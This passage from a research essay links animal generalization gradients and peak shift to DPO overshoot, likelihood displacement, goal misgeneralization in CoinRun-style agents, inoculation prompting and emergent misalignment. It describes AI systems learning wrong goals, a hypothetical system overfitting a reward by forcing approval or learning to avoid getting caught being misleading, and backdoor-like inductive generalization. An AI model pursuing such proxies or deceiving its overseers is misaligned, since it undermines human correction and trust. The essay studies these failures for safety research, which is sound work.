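½ + ½|p_c − p_r|,

where p_c and p_r are the rates of the habit in the two models. If one uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the other in 30 percent, that person would be right 75 percent of the time without reading a word. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on pairs from many models raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, but training it on pairs from just two models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Geng and colleagues' successes with 7B and 8B students therefore may not carry over to smaller ones.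 A student can move a long way from its rejected answers and still learn mostly style.

### Do answers become longer than any in the data?

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8B model with DPO on two sets of human preferences, one for dialogues and one for summaries. The chosen answers averaged only 5 percent longer than the rejected ones for dialogues and 8 percent longer for summaries. After training, the model's answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data.

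Average answer length can double without answers becoming longer than any in the training set. Dialogue answers in the training data varied so much in length that twice the average is only about one standard deviation above it, and many were that long. For summaries, twice the average is nearly three standard deviations above it, so summaries that long were far rarer. Park and colleagues show that typical lengths moved well outside the usual range of the data, which is a weaker result than exceeding the longest example.

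*BA-DPO* (2026) later trained models on a different set of human preferences and also found that DPO lengthened answers, by 96 tokens (words or word fragments) in a 0.5B model and by 68 in an 8B model. These increases are relative to the reference models, so they don't show whether the trained models' answers were longer than the longest ones in the data.

Models can also overshoot toward brevity. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the chosen answers followed a short template and many rejected answers were long. Before preference training, the model gave answers of about 28 words, and DPO shortened them to 15. A version of DPO designed to cancel out the style difference overcorrected. Its answers averaged 200 words at the best checkpoint and 382 at the last one, and some repeated a sentence or two until they reached the length limit.

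Changes in answer length have a separate explanation from similarity or the missing target, because the log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) explains that the margin grows with the number of tokens, so the reward gap between answers of unequal length partly reflects length. Its developers divide each sum by the length of the answer to prevent this. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also claims to prove that DPO is sensitive to length, and its modified version of DPO shortened answers by 10 to 40 percent.

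This can't be the whole explanation. Geng and colleagues divided by length in all their DPO runs, including the one that led to 81 bold sections. SamPO, another variant designed to remove the effect of token count, made answers longer than ordinary DPO did in the *BA-DPO* experiments.

Park and colleagues' explanation is that the learned reward behaves differently outside the training data. They calculated the implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and found that it hardly depended on length for answers in the data set. For answers that the trained model wrote itself, length accounted for 30 to 46 percent of the variation. Part of this effect would appear even if training never favored length. When a model writes its own answers, the average log ratio per token is positive as long as the model differs from its reference, so longer answers tend to have a higher implicit reward because they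 add up more terms.

Park and colleagues reduced the overshoot by adding α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) to βm in the loss, where |y| is the length of an answer. When the chosen answer is longer, this term lowers the loss without any change in the model. Answer lengths stayed much closer to those before preference training. The same term has worked less precisely in other studies. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), which repeated DPO over several rounds, it shortened answers by only about 6 percent. In *BA-DPO*, it removed 77 to 89 percent of the added length but left the models favoring shorter answers in pairs that differed in length.

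### When the chosen answer loses too

DPO's loss falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely overall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

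Razin and colleagues trace this to the weights the network uses to score each word. A word's score rises if its weights overlap with the chosen word's weights minus the rejected word's weights. Suppose the only relevant feature is agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is 0.5. Multiplying this by each word's own value gives score changes of 0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has risen relative to both.

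This is the closest match to peak shift in preference training. The largest gain goes to an answer that appeared in neither role, on the far side of the S+ from the S−. For whole answers, Razin and colleagues calculate a similarity score,

h⁺·h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²,

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the network's activations for the chosen and rejected answers, summed over their tokens. This is the overlap model's value for the S+ with the sign reversed. Two lights of equal intensity overlap with each other less than with themselves, so in that model the S+ always gains. It can lose only if the S− is more intense in the same direction, as "Never" is in the example.

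In their experiments, pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. Preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and removing the high-scoring pairs largely prevented this. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity between the two answers as an important cause of displacement and notes that developers' methods for making preference data tend to produce pairs of similar answers.

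### Overlapping gradients or an unlimited margin?

The main alternative to the peak-shift explanation is that the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the model beyond its examples, however similar they are to each other. Park and colleagues' results seem to support this. Answers were longer when β was smaller, and their length almost doubled within the first tenth of a pass through the data. They kept getting longer after that, although their quality, as judged by GPT-4, had stopped improving.

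How far a margin can grow depends on the labels. If the longer answer wins with probability p and nothing else distinguishes the answers, the loss is lowest at βm = log(p/(1 − p)), which is only 0.2 when p is 0.55. If the longer answer always wins, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The bold-section labels were perfectly consistent and the length labels were not, which may be one reason bold sections increased nearly fourteenfold while lengths only doubled.

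If overshoot happens because the loss has no target, adding one should prevent it. IPO, a variant of DPO, sets a fixed target margin, which *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a remedy for overfitting. Yet in *Style-Debiased DPO*, IPO cut answers to 2 words, compared with 15 for ordinary DPO. Razin and colleagues also found likelihood displacement with IPO. A fixed target can still be high, so these results don't rule out the unlimited margin as a cause, but they show that overshoot can happen without it.

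The effect of spacing does not cleanly separate the two explanations. Suppose a model writes 6 bold sections on average, with a variance of 4, and training adds a fixed amount w to an answer's score for every section. If the spread of counts is roughly bell-shaped, the average rises by 4w. To reach a margin of 2 between answers that differ by one section, w must be 2, and the average rises to 14. If the answers differ by four sections, w need only be 0.5, and the average rises to 8. The closer pair overshoots more, even though this example includes no gradient that declines with distance. Early in training, the more distant pair shifts the average more, because the first steps change w more when the answers differ more.

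The unlimited margin is also an incomplete explanation, because the margin can grow by making the rejected answer less likely, without affecting answers outside the pair. The kernel determines which other answers become more likely and the margin determines by how much, so a growing margin and overlapping gradients can operate together.

A peak with a decline beyond it would distinguish them. If the kernel falls off with distance, as it does for hue, longer training makes the peak taller but leaves it in the same place, and answers gather around it. If the score keeps rising along the attribute, answers keep moving in that direction until something else stops them. The 81 bold sections suggest a rising score, but a count is an intensity dimension, and the overlap model also predicts a rising score on such dimensions.

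### An experiment with a measurable peak

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on a graded S+ and S− and then measured where its responses peak. The bold-section experiment comes closest, but it used only neighboring numbers and measured the average count rather than the response at each count.

A direct test could use 20-sentence answers with exactly one sentence in bold. Moving the bold, like changing a hue, alters the stimulus without adding to it. The S+ would have the tenth sentence in bold, and the S− would have the eleventh, twelfth or fifteenth, with a separate copy of the model trained for each S− position. The two answers in a pair would otherwise be identical, which would rule out length and wording as causes of any shift.

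After training, the researchers would hold the weights fixed and calculate log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for prepared answers that put each of the 20 sentences in bold in turn. This would serve as the extinction test, with the advantage that the learner could not change during it. They would also record which sentence the model put in bold when it wrote freely.

Some copies should only imitate the S+, as Hanson's control birds trained only with theirs, and others should have the S+ and S− exchanged. A parallel experiment could vary how many sentences are in bold, to compare an intensity dimension. The researchers would need several values of β, a loss with a fixed target as well as DPO, and measurements throughout training, to compare different spacings both after equal numbers of training steps and at equal margins. They should also measure the representational distances between the answers before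 training, since moving from the first sentence to the second may be a larger change for the network than moving from the tenth to the eleventh.

If the kernel is Gaussian with a standard deviation of three sentences, the peak should be at about sentence 7.5 when the S− is the eleventh sentence, 7.9 when it is the twelfth and 9.1 when it is the fifteenth. The peak should stay there as training continues, with lower values on both sides. If the model learns that earlier is better, the values should rise all the way to the first sentence, and the bold type in freely written answers should keep moving toward the beginning with longer training or a smaller β. If the kernel is pointed, like Shepard's exponential, the peak should remain at the tenth sentence for every spacing.

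## What do the gradients predict about goal misgeneralization?

An agent that pursues the wrong goal has usually learned to respond to one feature of its training, such as a location, when its developers meant it to respond to another. The findings on animals and error-correcting networks suggest four predictions about when this happens and what the errors look like.

1. Behavior stays insensitive to a feature that never varied in training.
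2. Contrasting examples sharpen control by the feature in which they differ.
3. Errors point away from what training penalized, but only where it penalized something similar to what it rewarded.
4. Along a quantity, such as size or number, the error grows with the amount. Along other dimensions, such as hue, it peaks and fades.

The predictions about varied and unvaried features follow from experiments like Jenkins and Harrison's, in which pigeons' responses depended on a tone's pitch only after training had contrasted the tone with silence. The predictions about penalties and amounts follow from peak shift and the overlap model.

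### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In an experiment Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent was trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and nothing for anything else. The layout varied between levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

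The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. It had apparently learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it fairly often, so the number of coins it collects is weak evidence of its goal. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage might come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and ran past it.

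The agent's reward estimates provide more direct evidence. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference.

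The first prediction leads us to expect this, and the error-correction rule shows how it can happen. Suppose the coin activates one input at a strength of 1 and the end of the level activates another at 3, because it is larger and easier to detect. If the two always appear together with a target of 1, the coin ends up contributing 0.1 of the output and the end of the level 0.9. The network then makes no errors in training, so the rule leaves this division unchanged.

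However, a feature that never varied in training can still gain control of behavior if nothing more noticeable competes with it. Guttman and Kalish's pigeons had sloping gradients for color even though the color of their key stayed the same throughout training. We therefore can't predict what an agent will ignore just from a list of what stayed constant in training.

### Moving the coin in a few levels

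Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. This supports the prediction that contrasting examples sharpen the control over behavior of the feature they vary.

Even so few levels can matter because the error-correction rule changes the weights only when the output is wrong, however common the examples without errors are. In the network above, a coin away from the end produces an output of 0.1 when the target is 1, and the end without a coin produces 0.9 when the target is 0. These errors keep changing the weights until the coin contributes everything to the output and the end of the level contributes nothing. A smaller share of such levels slows this change but leads to the same final weights. A real agent must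 also touch a displaced coin before it can learn that the coin brings reward, but even agents that ignore the coin often touch it by accident.

The contrasts don't need to cover every case the agent will meet. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins placed at random within the last 20 percent of each training level, the agent generalized correctly to coins anywhere in the level.

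A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues had a less encouraging result. A mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The mouse did better as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner causes only small errors when the cheese is always near it.

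Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) state this problem mathematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do as well as possible by the wrong goal and still do badly by the right one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let total reward range from 0 to 1. An agent that follows the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α reward on average. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible score, it can stop at such an agent whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if 2 percent of levels are distinguishing, an agent that scores 0.98 might ignore the cheese completely.

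The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. The actual outcome also depends on which solutions the network favors, and in CoinRun 2 percent was enough for a large improvement.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method for finding the contrasts automatically. A second program chooses levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program can increase this shortfall by moving the cheese away from the corner, which gives the agent the practice it lacks. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result under this kind of training stays within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, but still sometimes failed.

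### Too many keys

The other well-known case from 2022 is a maze with keys and chests. The agent uses up one key for each chest it opens and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

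This again fits the prediction about unvaried features. There had always been a chest for every key, so the agent had never needed to check for one. Langosco and colleagues suggest another reason, that an agent can learn a goal more easily if it achieves the goal more often, as it does with collecting keys.

The agent wasted more effort when there were more keys, but this does not establish that errors grow with the amount, because the same would have happened even if each key attracted the agent no more than before. The experiment also compared only two ratios of keys to chests, which is too few to show the shape of a curve.

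CoinRun doesn't settle the gradient's shape either. In one test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. The critic's value estimate, however, was highest just before the wall. The actor's behavior suggests a response that continues past the trained range, while the critic's estimate suggests a peak, so the shape may depend on which part of an agent researchers measure.

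### Errors that point away from a penalty

CoinRun bears on the predictions about varied and unvaried features, but it provides no evidence for or against peak shift because it had no S− along the relevant dimension, the coin's position. An S− would have been a coin in a nearby position that gave no reward. The enemies and obstacles did stop the agent from earning reward, but learning to avoid them gave it no reason to prefer one coin position to another. The keys-and-chests game had no S− among the keys either.

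Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find one kind of object, such as a red cross, in a small maze. For some agents, the maze also contained a distractor, another kind of object that earned no reward. The researchers then gave each agent pairs of objects that it had not encountered together in training and recorded which one it reached first. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to its choices on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

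Brown and Young model training as a gradual change in the value of each color and shape. With a distractor present, each training step changes these values in proportion to

(1 − P_g)g − P_d d,

where g and d stand for the features of the goal and the distractor, weighted by how readily the network learns them. P_g and P_d are the agent's probabilities of going to each. As in Spence's theory and the overlap model, the effect of the unrewarded stimulus is subtracted from that of the rewarded one. Objects that resemble the distractor lose value, so errors should point away from it. If the distractor has nothing in common with the goal or the test objects, it should have no such effect.

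How strongly the agent is pushed away from the distractor depends on P_d. An agent that never goes to the distractor isn't pushed away from it. This resembles Terrace's finding that pigeons showed no peak shift if they had learned the discrimination with few or no errors, although Brown and Young developed their formula for a different purpose.

When Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the choices of agents trained with distractors much better than guessing did. Its average error, measured as a divergence between probabilities, was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for guessing. This indirectly supports the subtraction. Brown and Young didn't test whether an agent's favorite object shifted away from the distractor, and their separate shapes and colors don't form a scale along which a peak could shift.

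A coin game could test this prediction. During training, gold coins would earn points and slightly more orange coins would earn nothing. In the test, the agent would choose between coins of many hues, all equally easy to reach. If the prediction holds, it should prefer coins slightly greener than gold and choose coins less often as their hue moves further away. If the rewarded coins were instead larger than the unrewarded ones, the agent's preference should keep rising with size. The nearest existing result is the jump in bold headings after preference training, but that experiment measured writing style rather than the pursuit of a goal.

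### Overshadowing and blocking

In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level predicted reward equally well, yet one of them gained nearly all the control over the agent's behavior. Psychologists distinguish two forms of this cue competition. In overshadowing, a more noticeable cue keeps another from gaining control when the animal learns about both together. In blocking, the animal learns less about a cue added later because it already relies on an earlier one.

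*Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning* (vom Saal, 1967) describes a 1961 experiment often used to illustrate the selection of one cue over another. George Reynolds taught two pigeons to tell a white triangle on red from a white circle on green, a task they could solve using either color or shape. In a later test, one bird responded only to color and the other only to shape, a difference that could not have been detected from their performance in training.

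Reynolds's experiment doesn't prove overshadowing, because it trained no birds with color or shape alone. Rudolph and Van Houten's experiment provides better evidence, because the tone gained more control over pigeons that worked without a light than over those that worked with one.

To test for blocking, vom Saal first trained six pigeons to peck at a pale red key and not at a pale green one. One never learned the difference, and he left it out of the results. He then added a tone to the red key and noise to the green one. Another six birds received only this second stage. Vom Saal then tested the birds without food and divided the number of pecks during the tone by the total during both sounds. A value of 0.5 means the sounds had no influence, and 1 means the bird pecked only during the tone. The average was 0.58 for the birds that already knew the colors and 0.75 for the others.

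Blocking of the sounds depended on the birds having learned that color signaled when food was available. Earlier reward at the red light did not block the sounds by itself, since a third group that had earned food at the red light without ever seeing the green one averaged 0.90.

The error-correction rule explains blocking. If color already produces the correct output, there is no error left when the sounds appear, so their weights don't change. In goal misgeneralization, the same process could preserve a wrong goal from an early stage of training. Even if a later stage rewarded the right feature every time, the agent might learn little about it, because the old feature already leads to the reward.

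Brown and Young observed both kinds of competition in their agents, though they use neither term. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects. Red gained much more control over behavior when paired with the diamond, the less noticeable shape. In their fitted model, if all values start at zero, a red ring gets 25 percent of the trained object's value after training on a red cross and 47 percent after training on a red diamond.

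They also trained agents on two goals in succession. If the goals shared a feature, such as the color red, the value of that feature grew and the agents learned much less about the new shape. In the fitted model, an agent trained on a red diamond already gives a red cross 42 percent of the value at which training would stop. Training on the red cross therefore adds only the remaining 58 percent, and part of that goes to the color again.

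Values from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the second goal didn't include the feature. The order of the stages mattered when the goals shared a feature, but a version of the model that ignored order fitted the whole set of agents nearly as well. Blocking therefore occurs in these agents, but explains a fairly small part of the differences between them. Brown and Young used one network design and one kind of maze, so the importance of blocking in larger systems is unknown.

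### Which feature does a network learn first?

To use cue competition for prediction, developers need to know which feature a network is likely to rely on. A 2020 experiment by Harshay Shah (not the Shah of the anti-expert experiment) and colleagues, recounted in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), gives an extreme case. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. The result was the same for larger networks and for networks trained with several standard methods of improving robustness.

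This preference for features that allow a simpler solution is called simplicity bias. One explanation is gradient starvation, in which a feature learned early removes most of the error and leaves little to drive the learning of other features. This resembles the explanation of blocking, except that the feature gets its head start from being easier to learn, not from earlier training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks can rely on a few coarse patterns in images of textures even when a larger number of fine details would predict the answer better.

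Learning order is only part of the explanation. *Representation biases* (2025) describes networks that learned a hard feature before an easy one. That order reduced the difference in how strongly the networks represented the two features, but did not remove it.

A network may still represent a feature that has no influence on its behavior. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* argues, from an analysis of the networks' internal structure, that they do represent the photographs beside the digits. If so, a little further training might get them to use the ignored feature. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization similarly requires that a little further training could get a network to perform the intended task.

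People have a similar preference for simplicity. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) gave 207 people a task with a rule and some exceptions, and trained a small network on each person's exact sequence of trials. Both the people and the networks showed simplicity biases.

However, which features are easy to learn depends on the network and the task. Brown and Young's agents generalized more by shape than by color. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Although both experiments used image-processing networks and the same reinforcement learning algorithm, even a simple preference for shape over color did not hold in both.

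### Accounting for a behavior in the prompt

Cue competition can also limit the spread of an unwanted behavior. In inoculation prompting, developers add to the training examples an instruction that accounts for the behavior, then omit the instruction when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." With no system prompt, or with one asking for a helpful and harmless assistant, these models did not show the broad misalignment that training on such code can cause.

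In the error-correction example for system prompts, half of a behavior carried over to other contexts when the prompt's own input was as strong as the input that all contexts share. Less carries over if an instruction in the prompt already produces part of the behavior. If training pushes the behavior toward a strength of 1 and the prompt already produces it at 0.8, only 0.2 remains to learn. Half of that goes to the shared input, so the behavior appears in other contexts at a strength of 0.1.

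This is how blocking works, and it implies that an instruction should work better the more strongly it produces the unwanted behavior before training. A separate paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports this pattern. Developers can therefore compare many candidate instructions with little compute before they train anything. They also need to check that the instruction doesn't already produce the behavior they want to teach, because it would then limit how far that behavior generalizes too.

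Zhao and colleagues' number trigger fits this account, since it did little to confine misaligned answers and presumably wasn't already associated with misbehavior. But they used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

One weakness of the method is that models can refuse to follow the instruction, which leaves most of the behavior to be learned in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behavior for this reason or a similar one. It tested ten rewordings of one prompt, and the best told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor."

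The other weakness is that the model still learns the behavior. In the experiments with insecure code, the short prompts "You are evil" and "You are malicious" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" brought it back to some degree, as did the opposite instruction, "You write secure code." The behavior seems to have a generalization gradient around the training prompt, and a prompt's closeness to the training prompt on that gradient doesn't depend only on the instruction it contains.

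### Correcting too little or too much

More contrasts and more training may narrow a goal that is too broad, but only as accurately as the reward allows. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes presents this as a dilemma for a future AI with a brain-like design, in which one learning process builds a model of the world and another adjusts the system's motivations. The longer the second process runs, the more closely those motivations fit the reward, including its mistakes. For instance, if human approval counts as reward, the system may learn to force people to approve.

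Stopping the adjustments early avoids some of this overfitting but leaves the system's motivations too broad. Byrnes's example is a system motivated by "human flourishing," a concept made up of loosely connected associations. A new situation may fit some of them well and others badly. A person can then consult the feelings that gave rise to the concept, but the system has only the associations. Its motivations would also depend on what it happened to learn first, as in Brown and Young's two-stage agents.

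Byrnes doubts that the intended goal's simplicity will lead networks to learn it first, which would let developers stop training before the reward's mistakes take hold. "Don't get caught being misleading" is hardly more complicated than "don't be misleading," and he expects a system to learn the former first because it is tied directly to people's annoyance. He thinks blocking some adjustments and allowing others is more promising. In his account of human compassion, the brain updates its sense of other people mainly when people are present, so we don't unlearn compassion in their absence. He does not claim to have a design that would do this in an AI.

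Both sides of the dilemma have some support in simpler systems. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) finds that more data sometimes helps networks by ruling out trivial shortcuts. In other cases, limiting the data keeps them from learning complicated, unreliable cues. The proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and they acknowledge that it may not be. If the reward were wrong there, a program that seeks out the agent's largest shortfalls could train the agent hardest on the reward's mistakes.

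The argument is harder to apply to today's language models. They learn concepts such as flourishing from vast amounts of human writing, and critics of Byrnes point out that the models often extend these concepts sensibly to odd cases. Byrnes agrees that today's models are mostly fine in this respect. He attributes this to their imitation of people, and expects imitation to matter less as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

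## Where does the comparison break down?

A gradient for key pecking plots a single response on the vertical axis. Pursuing a goal takes many different movements, so a gradient for a goal needs a measure that isn't tied to any one response.

### From pecks to pursuit

Drawing a separate gradient for each movement leads to the wrong prediction. Suppose an agent must make 50 correct moves in a row to reach a coin. It hardly ever makes a mistake in familiar levels, but in less familiar ones it gets each move right with a probability of 0.98, so it completes the route there only 36 percent of the time. A gradual decline in every movement would therefore produce an agent that gets stuck rather than one that skillfully reaches the wrong place. If a gradient applies here, it must describe how strongly each possible target attracts the agent.

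Strength of pursuit could replace response rate if researchers could measure it separately from skill. One candidate is the length of the detour an agent will make. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so that a reward n steps away counts for only γⁿ of its full value V, where γ is slightly less than 1. Suppose an agent goes equally often to a greenish coin 20 steps away and to a gold coin, the kind it was trained on, 60 steps away. Then

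V_green γ²⁰ = V_gold γ⁶⁰,

and with γ at 0.99 the greenish coin is worth 0.67 times as much to the agent as the gold one. Repeating this for many hues would give a gradient of value. Peak shift would appear as a hue for which the agent walks further than it does for gold.

A single number for each target may not describe an agent's choices, but an experiment can check this. If the agent accepts up to 40 extra steps to get gold instead of green, and up to 30 to get green instead of blue, it should accept up to 70 to get gold instead of blue. These limits should stay the same when the route requires different movements, such as opening doors instead of jumping over pits. The experimenters would also have to run every route with gold coins to show that the agent can complete it. If the trade-offs don't add up, or if they change with the movements required, the agent has a set of habits that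 no single gradient can summarize.

With language models, researchers already count many different answers as one kind of behavior. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers about one subject, then counted unsafe answers of any kind about others, such as cooking and home repairs. Across model families and most training settings, the rate outside the trained subject followed from the rate within it:

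Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in).

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. The constants α and β differ for each pair of subjects. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the formula accounted for 97 percent of the variation. It was less accurate for models left out of the fitting, with a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for excessive flattery and agreement. The rate in one subject therefore helps predict the rate in another, even when the answers have little wording in common. But it measures a tendency in separate answers, not the pursuit of an outcome through a series of actions.

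A count can also combine different kinds of response. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that appeared to develop emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on several benign data sets. Reading the answers showed that the usual scoring method had counted several types of response that didn't fit the definition. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) also distinguishes models fine-tuned on insecure code from jailbroken models, which comply with harmful requests. Two models could therefore have the same misalignment rate for different reasons.

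The same problem exists in research on people and animals. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) warn against equating successful generalization with any one mechanism. A person can reach the same answer by combining several experiences into a general summary while learning, or by retrieving separate memories and combining them only when a question comes up.

### Distances taken from the behavior they explain

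Suppose a bird generalizes from one color to another 37 percent of the time. If we define the distance between the colors as the d for which e^(−d) = 0.37, the distance is about 1 and Shepard's law fits perfectly. The law would fit any other percentage just as well, because we calculated the distance from the response that the law is supposed to predict.

A third color makes the exponential law testable if all three colors must lie on a line. If A is one unit from B, and C is one unit from B on the other side, then A and C are two units apart. The exponential law predicts generalization between A and C 14 percent of the time, while a Gaussian gradient with the same value at one unit predicts 2 percent. But if the colors can lie anywhere on a plane, with A and C each still one unit from B, then A and C can be anywhere from 0 to 2 units apart, and the exponential law can fit any figure from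 14 to 100 percent.

A set of n stimuli gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs to measure, while a map with k dimensions has nk − k(k + 1)/2 adjustable numbers. Ten colors on a line have 45 pairs and only 9 adjustable numbers, so the data can easily contradict the law. A nine-dimensional map of the same colors has 45 adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any data. Marjieh and colleagues' four-dimensional maps are much closer to the one-dimensional case, with 7,140 pairs of photographs and 470 adjustable numbers. A map built from confusions or similarity judgments can therefore support a real law if it has few dimensions, but it doesn't show where to put an untested stimulus.

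Ghirlanda and Enquist chose receptor activity as their space because a physiologist can measure how receptors respond to a light before any bird has seen it in an experiment. Likewise, researchers can record a network's activations for any input before fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues did when they measured how far test prompts were from harmful training data. They measured those distances without using the answers the models would later give, which removes the most serious circularity.

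*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) shows how useful such a measurement can be. The study trained models to imitate the human side of chatbot conversations, one for each data set, and tested every model on all the data sets. It also measured how easily a simple classifier could tell two data sets apart, which does not require training the imitation models. The more easily the classifier could tell two data sets apart, the worse the models transferred between them, with a correlation of 0.80 for Llama-based models and 0.86 for Qwen-based ones. However, the study measured transfer by how well a model predicts text, and a harmful habit may spread differently.

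Researchers who measure distance before fine-tuning still have to choose how to define it. For a network with 48 layers, two distance formulas and two ways of summarizing a prompt give 192 possible distances. If researchers pick the one that best fits the results, the behavior has still influenced the distance.

Plain distance failed to predict the effect of rewording a prompt, so Li and colleagues fitted a direction in the original model's activations to the fine-tuned model's evilness scores. This direction predicted fairly well how the scores would change when they paraphrased prompts or added random tokens. The test was fair because it used altered prompts, but the method can't make predictions until there is a misaligned model whose scores can be used to fit the direction.

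Even a distance chosen in advance cannot determine how far a behavior spreads, because the spread also depends on which layers of the network are trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the bottom three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope β for home repairs was 0.63. When they trained only the top three, it was 0.37. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions and 10 percent of home-repair questions. If further training raises the medical figure to 84 percent, the home-repair figure rises to 26 percent with a slope of 0.63 but only 18 percent with a slope of 0.37, even though the distance between the two sets of questions in the original model is the same. For flattery and agreement, the rates in other subjects nearly matched the rate in the trained subject whether the bottom or top layers were trained, so there was hardly any gradient between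 subjects.

The kernel might deal with this better than distance does. It adds up contributions only from weights that training can change, so it would differ between training the bottom layers and training the top ones. Researchers can calculate it before fine-tuning, which avoids the circularity. It would be an improvement only if it predicted the two slopes.

A measure of distance between contexts would also need updating as a model changes. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model without a system prompt could move other contexts closer to its default persona, and that behaviors later trained in those contexts spread more widely. In a more extreme case, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer,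 and the direction of the effect reversed repeatedly as the original training progressed. A distance can predict that an effect will be small, but not that it will reverse. A kernel could in principle predict both, because it can be negative.

### Bird names and the nineteenth century

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) found that a model trained on outdated bird names came to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). A question about politics has little in common with a question about a bird, but the model's answers to both fit the kind of writer who would use the old names.

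On this view, a model infers a hidden cause of its training examples and then behaves accordingly on every subject the cause affects. Suppose a modern writer is at first 1,000 times as likely as a nineteenth-century one, and a nineteenth-century writer is twice as likely to use each outdated bird name. Ten such names multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, which makes the two writers about equally likely. Ten more make the nineteenth-century writer about 1,000 times as likely as the modern one. The model would then write like a nineteenth-century author about politics and medicine as well as birds. Fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but it may have a similar effect.

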